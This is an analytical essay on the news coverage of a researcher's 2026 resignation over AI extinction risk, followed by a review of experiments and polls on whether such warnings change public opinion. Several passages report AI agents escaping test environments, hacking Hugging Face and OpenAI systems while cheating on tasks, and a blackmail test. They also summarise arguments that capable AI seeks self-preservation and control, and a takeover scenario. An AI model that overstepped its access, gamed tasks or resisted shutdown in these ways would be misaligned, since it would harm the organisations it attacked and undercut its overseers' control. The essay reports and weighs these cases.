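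The attack is also better evidence than the blackmail test in Roher's film, because the researchers hadn't set up a situation to test whether the agents would break into another company. It supports the claim that a system with an ordinary goal may seek access its makers never meant it to have. But the agents were trying to cheat on tasks, and showing that such behavior could lead to human extinction takes much more argument.

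## A researcher's resignation becomes a television story, September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". By Thursday night he had given interviews to Fox, CNN and CBS. He had no prize like Geoffrey Hinton's and revealed no company secrets, so it isn't obvious why the networks interviewed him so quickly.

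### Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply

Coxon's most quoted claim was that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone this decade. He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). But *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), an article on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, reports that he thought many OpenAI employees, who are also building AI, hadn't fully grasped the possible consequences.

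Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He thought the danger from today's public models was low. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising very capable systems, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

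Axios introduced all three men as warning about this decade, but Hubinger's figure covers ten years and Coxon's deadline is about four years away. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years would come to about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted the next day that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds.

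### From X to television in a day

Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, so other newsrooms had a reported story to follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had covered Hubinger's reply by 3:33 a.m. New York time. By 3 p.m. that day, the story was on CNN's *What We Know with Max Foster* (2026), which led with the war with Iran and oil at $100 a barrel. The same day, NPR covered it in Huo (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, and Bret Baier of Fox News and Anderson Cooper of CNN both interviewed Coxon.

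The view count rose just as fast. PBS put it at 70 million on Wednesday evening, and Axios at 110 million and then 115 million. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) put it at over 150 million by Thursday afternoon. X counts a view whenever it shows a post to a user, including repeats. If the average view lasted two seconds, 150 million views would total five million minutes, about the same as 700,000 people watching a seven-minute television report. The post probably mattered more because it reached producers and politicians than because of the time people spent reading it.

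Coxon attributed the reaction to "timing", because AI agents had recently escaped from several test environments. Forlini adds that people were already anxious about data centres and jobs. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Amrith Ramkumar, who had interviewed Coxon for the Journal, also mentions how severe the claims were and that Coxon was leaving the industry.

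Coxon's resignation alone can't explain the attention it received. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing his shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, yet he got far less attention. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a written report for CNN, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman pointed out that Anthropic began when worried employees left OpenAI. Unlike earlier leavers, Coxon had the escaped agents and Hubinger's reply. Ramkumar thought the company's other researchers might have distanced themselves from Coxon. Instead, reporters had a senior scientist, still in his job, who agreed and gave a number.

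### How, how soon and why

Cooper's interview covered how AI could kill people, how soon, and why the companies continue. The Israeli channel i24NEWS gives a detailed account in *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*. Coxon described autonomous agents breaking into critical infrastructure and making biological weapons. He said present models aren't clever enough to outwit people and cause their extinction. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to produce better AI without people, and the better AI then does the same. He thought this could begin in the next year or two. The celebrity news site TMZ summed up the interview in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), saying that we don't "yet" have to worry about AI wiping out the world.

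Coxon cited two pieces of evidence for the pace, a major mathematical problem that OpenAI's system had solved that Tuesday and the agents that had broken into other organisations' computers two months before. Both are good evidence that AI can do difficult work without help, but weaker evidence for an explosion, because AI research also depends on computing time. If thinking and programming take up half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the other half, AI that did the first half instantly would only double the project's speed. AI might also find ways to need fewer experiments, which is why researchers disagree so much about how fast progress would be.

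In i24NEWS's account, Coxon explains what the agents might use against people but not why they would attack. Ramkumar gave a slightly better explanation on PBS, saying that models which train themselves might learn to reject human commands, then take control of drones or robots and decide that humans aren't necessary for their objectives. But this doesn't explain why the models would kill people, since they would have a reason to do so only if people were in the way. Geoff Bennett, the presenter, didn't question this. He also attributed the estimate of roughly 10 per cent to Coxon, but it was Hubinger's estimate, and he had put it at more than 10 per cent.

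Cooper pressed harder on what the companies really want when they request government oversight. Coxon thought they were sincere. In Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, a transcribed clip that matches i24NEWS's account, he said executives feel "compelled to race towards building a deadly technology" because they don't trust anyone else to get there safely. He said they would love an international body to let them go at a reasonable pace. Liv Boeree had described the same trap at TED.

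But Sam Altman had told the Senate in May 2025 that requiring approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", which is hard to reconcile with begging for regulation. Coxon was also more critical in an interview with Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If the fear of rivals is exaggerated, a company would lose less by slowing down than its leaders think, and the race is partly their own choice.

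On Fox, Baier's programme promoted the interview with the words "ultimate super weapon". According to The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a sceptical commentary, Coxon told Baier that countries had no choice but to cooperate because an arms race would be disastrous. The caption works against that message, because people usually want their own side to have the better weapon, whereas Coxon was worried about a machine that no side could control. Fox News used "super weapon" again in *Ex-Anthropic researcher warns AI could become a ‘super weapon’*, in which a panel on the daytime show *Outnumbered* discusses the warning. Baier also released a podcast interview, where Markey (2026), in *One on One*, introduces Coxon as someone who helped build the technology.

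CBS News first covered Jacob Coxon's resignation without interviewing him, in *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job*, and then interviewed him. In *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, he says the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*, a comparison that most researchers who warn about AI try to avoid. The comparison was less embarrassing than in 2023, after AI agents escaped that summer, but it still suggests a machine that hates people.

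The first long interview was on 10 September with Kelly, whose programme goes out on satellite radio and YouTube. She asked about a possible political motive and a connection with Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Viewers were entitled to know about any connection, but it couldn't show whether the danger is real.

### *CBS Sunday Morning*, 27 September

David Pogue's longer report on the subject, *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, aired on *CBS Sunday Morning* nearly three weeks after the post. He begins by calling the loss of control to computers one of the oldest plots in science fiction, and says that it happened this summer inside an unmarked building in San Francisco.

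The summer's best-known incident was the attack on Hugging Face that *AI Gone Wild* later reconstructed. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced because developers can learn little about a model's hacking skill if it refuses to hack. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, and OpenAI then tightened its security and monitoring.

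The reduced safeguards make the incident a poor guide to what a customer's chatbot will do, but it is still not reassuring, because the test itself caused the damage. Witnesses had been asking Congress since 2023 to require safety tests before release, on the assumption that testing is a safe way to find out what a model can do.

According to CBS News, Pogue talked to Kokotajlo, Hinton and Alex Turner about AI teaching itself to become smarter and about bots going rogue, and asked Andrew Ng whether to take the recent declarations seriously. All four had argued their positions publicly before.

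Kokotajlo is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with colleagues in 2025. It describes an AI that takes over a company's programming and then its research, with each generation helping to build the next until people can no longer check the newest one's goals. Everyone dies in one of the two endings. The scenario is useful because it commits him to dates and steps that others can check, but a long chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Hinton argues that any capable AI will try to stay alive and gain control because doing so helps it achieve its other goals.

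Turner, a safety researcher, helped prove a mathematical version of Hinton's claim. Suppose a machine can be switched off, or stay on and choose among nine other final outcomes. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, being switched off ranks first one time in ten, so 90 per cent of possible goals favour staying on. Turner has since cautioned against reading too much into this work, because it concerns perfect agents with randomly chosen goals, and developers don't choose goals at random.

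Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team, made the remark about overpopulation on Mars that Sam Harris quoted at TED. In 2023 he also accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. That argument is about motive, and it doesn't apply to Hinton or to Turner's theorem. Pogue's questions may have encouraged it, because a guest who has to say whether a warning is serious has less reason to say which step of the argument is wrong.

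### Alarm, blunder or advertisement

Some journalists and critics took the event as a warning about AI safety. According to Axios, others thought Hubinger had made a nightmarish communications mistake, or that Anthropic was using fear as marketing a few weeks before a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

Coxon's conduct supports the first view. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares, and he left after four, which cost him money. He still had equity in OpenAI, so Ramkumar was wrong to say that he no longer had "skin in the game". His warning was also consistent with what others in the industry were saying. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after the post, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment.

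Coxon's warning gave few details. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he disclosed nothing about their practices. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. This fear is reasonable, but it is a much weaker charge than saying that neither company "is acting responsibly". Some critics overlooked his proposal for a temporary ban on more capable models if companies and governments couldn't agree to slow down.

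The evidence that Hubinger made a mistake is mostly the timing. A company about to sell shares has reason not to want its head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan for its most dangerous product. He also put a technical estimate in a single post for people who had never heard of p(doom). But he was repeating a view that many researchers had held for years, and it could be true even if it was bad publicity.

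The theory that AI warnings are marketing predates Coxon's post. In June Cal Newport, a computer scientist, told Amanpour and Company that AI companies should stop "doom trolling", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the company being regulated. Fear can make a product sound powerful, and Coxon did plan the publicity, including the exclusive with the Journal. But Coxon was also accusing both former employers of recklessness and giving up shares in one of them. Anthropic may have gained from the attention, but nobody has produced evidence that it arranged the resignation. The known facts fit a warning from Coxon better than an advertisement.

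### From September to the midterm elections

The story stayed on air because there was more news. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, an NPR report on 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) asked whether AI could wipe out humanity and how. Two days later, OpenAI's disclosure of six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour prompted PBS News to interview Coxon himself in *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Comedians took up the subject that month, and in late November CBS News interviewed Yoshua Bengio.

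Producers booked Coxon because of the post, so it clearly caused some of this coverage. Its effect on politics is much harder to establish. Sanders briefed senators on 16 September, but Axios reported his plans the day after the post, and he had probably begun arranging the briefing before Coxon published it. A few days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening phase.

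Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. In November Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, and Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. Public alarm may have made these proposals easier to announce, but the hacking incidents would have given the executives a reason to act even if Coxon had left quietly.

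The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. AI was a newly prominent issue, but according to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news outlet Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Even in those, voters could have been reacting to a nearby data centre without having heard of Coxon.

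## Whether the warnings change what viewers think

Millions of people saw Jacob Coxon's warning, but view counts don't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Experiments suggest that such warnings make people slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, without making them care less about the harm it already does. In polls, worry about extinction has fallen and risen again since 2023, and few of the people who expect extinction treat AI as a political priority.

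### Headlines about extinction and present harms

Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni had complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

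The headlines about existential threats slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. When participants in the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which could have been due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

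Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. One result in the second experiment did support the critics. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which was larger. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three of those would look significant by chance, so one such result isn't surprising. In every group, participants thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones.

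Participants in the experiments read five headlines, which is closer to hearing Peter Doocy's question at the White House than to watching a documentary. The experiments also can't show whether the effect lasted until the following week. And they tested readers, whereas some of the critics were worried about institutions. Even if a reader can worry about two things at once, a producer with an hour to fill has to leave something out, as CNN's did. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the results count against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open.

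### An hour with Nate Soares

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch one of the films or TED talks about extinction. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard survey of people who chose to attend an event on AI risk. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes, roughly the length of a TED talk. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed the same survey before and after.

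Participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad bands and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people stayed in the same band.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Most television viewers are also newcomers, so a broadcast might influence them more than people who follow the field. But 15 people is a very small sample, and they had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, so they may not be typical of television viewers.

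The study had no comparison group, and its two authors were Soares and Kestin, the speaker and the moderator. People may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. The results also leave out half the audience. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across the room was about 3 points.

Testimonials are even weaker evidence. Some of Yudkowsky's admirers say he brought them into the field, and they are probably right. But viewers who stopped watching a talk after two minutes have no reason to write about it, so testimonials can't show how often talks persuade people.

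### Which messages people pick

Raising someone's estimate of a risk is different from getting them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forced them to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could have called everything important.

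Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The method ranks messages against one another and doesn't measure whether any of them changes minds. A message could come last and still be more persuasive than no message at all. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One odd line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and existential risk might also have scored better with different wording. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners arguing for a strategy, which calls for some caution. But they are worried about extinction themselves and say early warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail.

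Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the result, including that people avoid reminders of death and that they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with *The Day After*, the nuclear war film that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wanted to imitate. The film was full of death, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success. They reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities. That supports the second explanation, and the first adds little to it. It also suggests that warnings about AI may become more persuasive as real incidents accumulate.

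### Polls from spring 2023 to 2025

Polls can track opinion across a whole country for years, but only if pollsters repeat their questions. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable long-run data on AI is rare because most surveys measure opinion only once.

One of the better polling series comes from Britain, where YouGov asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), 5 per cent chose robots or AI in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022, and 17 per cent by about the time of the extinction statement in 2023. AI was the only cause to gain over those last 15 months, though it remained far behind nuclear war at 55 per cent, climate change at 38 and pandemics at 29. The share who thought an extinction event likely in their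 lifetime stayed at around one in ten, so Britons had apparently changed their minds about the likely causes of extinction without becoming more afraid that it would happen.

Support for government contingency plans against AI rose much more, by 20 points in a year to 64 per cent. The warnings may have caused some of this rise, but so may the release of ChatGPT between the two polls.

Americans grew more uneasy over the same period. America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* reports that the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following year. Pew's question didn't mention extinction, but a Monmouth University poll asked about an existential threat in January 2023, and 55 per cent were worried, according to AI Impacts. The same share wanted a federal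 agency to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs. The Monmouth poll came before the pause letter, the extinction statement and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation.

YouGov has also asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table draws on two YouGov (2023) polls, one of 20,810 adults in April and a smaller one in November, as well as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and YouGov (2025).

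| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Events shortly before, or since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | GPT-4, the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in TIME |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | The extinction statement, Senate hearings, Hinton on *60 Minutes* |
| Late November 2024 | 36% | Hinton's Nobel Prize |
| March 2025 | 37% | President Trump's repeal of the safety-testing order |
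| Late June 2025 | 43% | Hinton on CBS, Yoshua Bengio's and Tristan Harris's TED talks |

Concern didn't rise during the months of 2023 when eminent people were warning about extinction on television almost every week. By the end of 2024 it was ten points lower than in the first poll, though that poll may have been taken when concern was at a peak.

The rise in concern about extinction in spring 2025 is more likely to have come from Americans growing more negative about AI in general than from new warnings. Other worries rose by similar amounts over the same three months. The share very concerned about deepfakes went from 58 to 63 per cent, about dependence on technology from 45 to 50, and about fewer face-to-face conversations from 41 to 46. A talk about extinction wouldn't obviously make people worry about deepfakes.

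### Could a poll detect one broadcast?

Hinton's *60 Minutes* interview in October 2023 had 9.68 million viewers, equal to about 3.7 per cent of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. If it had made one in ten of those viewers newly concerned about extinction, the share of adults who were concerned would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points. If it had persuaded every viewer who wasn't already concerned, the rise would still have been only about 2 points. YouGov's polls of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of around 4 points, so they would probably have missed even that.

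Clips and newspaper reports would have brought the interview to more people, but a poll still couldn't separate its effect from the effects of months of other coverage, news of layoffs and people's own use of new products. The fall between April and November 2023 therefore doesn't prove that Hinton persuaded nobody.

### Before and after September 2026

The coverage after Coxon's resignation was heavier than any in 2023, so a national poll was more likely to show an effect. Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after the coverage. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the figure at 53 per cent at the end of September.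 The 11-point rise therefore came before the coverage, and the figure did not rise again afterwards. That may be partly because the question was about daily life, since someone can find a chatbot useful every day and still think its successors might kill everyone.

Opinion seems to have shifted more on questions about risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on a poll taken ten days after Coxon's post, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a rise in worry in Britain in the same month.

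In America, concern rose mostly among liberals. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Those polls are three years apart, so they can't isolate the effect of one month. But conservatives had heard the warnings too, when Elon Musk spoke to Tucker Carlson and Coxon spoke to Bret Baier. If viewers were responding to the argument alone, some conservatives should also have become more concerned. Partisanship probably explains part of the gap, since a Republican president was saying that AI needed no guardrail except himself.

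The most alarming number that autumn was Quinnipiac's finding that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Beside YouGov's 43 per cent from June 2025 it looks like a huge surge, but the questions aren't the same. Far more people will agree that something could "potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. Different questions have given very different answers even within a year:

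- In October 2025, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, in a Yahoo and YouGov survey described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).
- In May and June 2026, 27 per cent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, as reported by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
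- In mid-September 2026, 63 per cent feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

A journalist could use the last two to claim that fear more than doubled in a summer, but that claim wouldn't be credible unless people were asked the same question both times.

### What people raise themselves

As with AI researchers, the public's answers depend on whether the pollster mentions the danger first. When asked directly, around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. When asked, without prompting, which problems matter most, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

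Jain's poll shows the gap within one group of voters. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did name AI. So about 7 per cent of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, against about 5 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity evidently made little difference to what people considered urgent. Some may have been thinking of a date centuries away, and others may have ticked "likely" without much conviction.

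Attention has been brief as well. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Search data can miss people who learned all they wanted from television, or who were worried by Hinton and searched for his name instead. Still, the data fit the polls, in which concern fell after 2023. It is too early to know whether the alarm of September 2026 will last longer, though incidents that could sustain it have come more steadily.

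### Action, resignation and distrust

Fear hasn't stopped people using AI. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about the technology, compared with half of all Americans. About half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. SmarterArticles finds this puzzling, but people who fear extinction can use chatbots without hypocrisy, because one person giving them up does nothing to make superintelligence less likely.

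There are some signs of resignation. In research by Trippenbach and colleagues, people described technological change as something that happens to them. Even those who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the issue with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

People support regulation when a pollster offers it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, however, and their support may stem more from worry about other dangers. Asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves, which is the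 danger Yudkowsky, Bengio and Hinton have spent years explaining.

Distrust is more common than activism. Seventy-four per cent of Americans in the same poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and three in five Britons dislike the big AI firms, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. The warnings can't account for all of this, because the share of Americans who told Rutgers they were angry about AI had already risen from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent before Coxon resigned. Distrust can also make a warning less convincing. When Dario Amodei asks for rules to prevent a catastrophe, most of his audience already doubts him and may take the request as another sales pitch.
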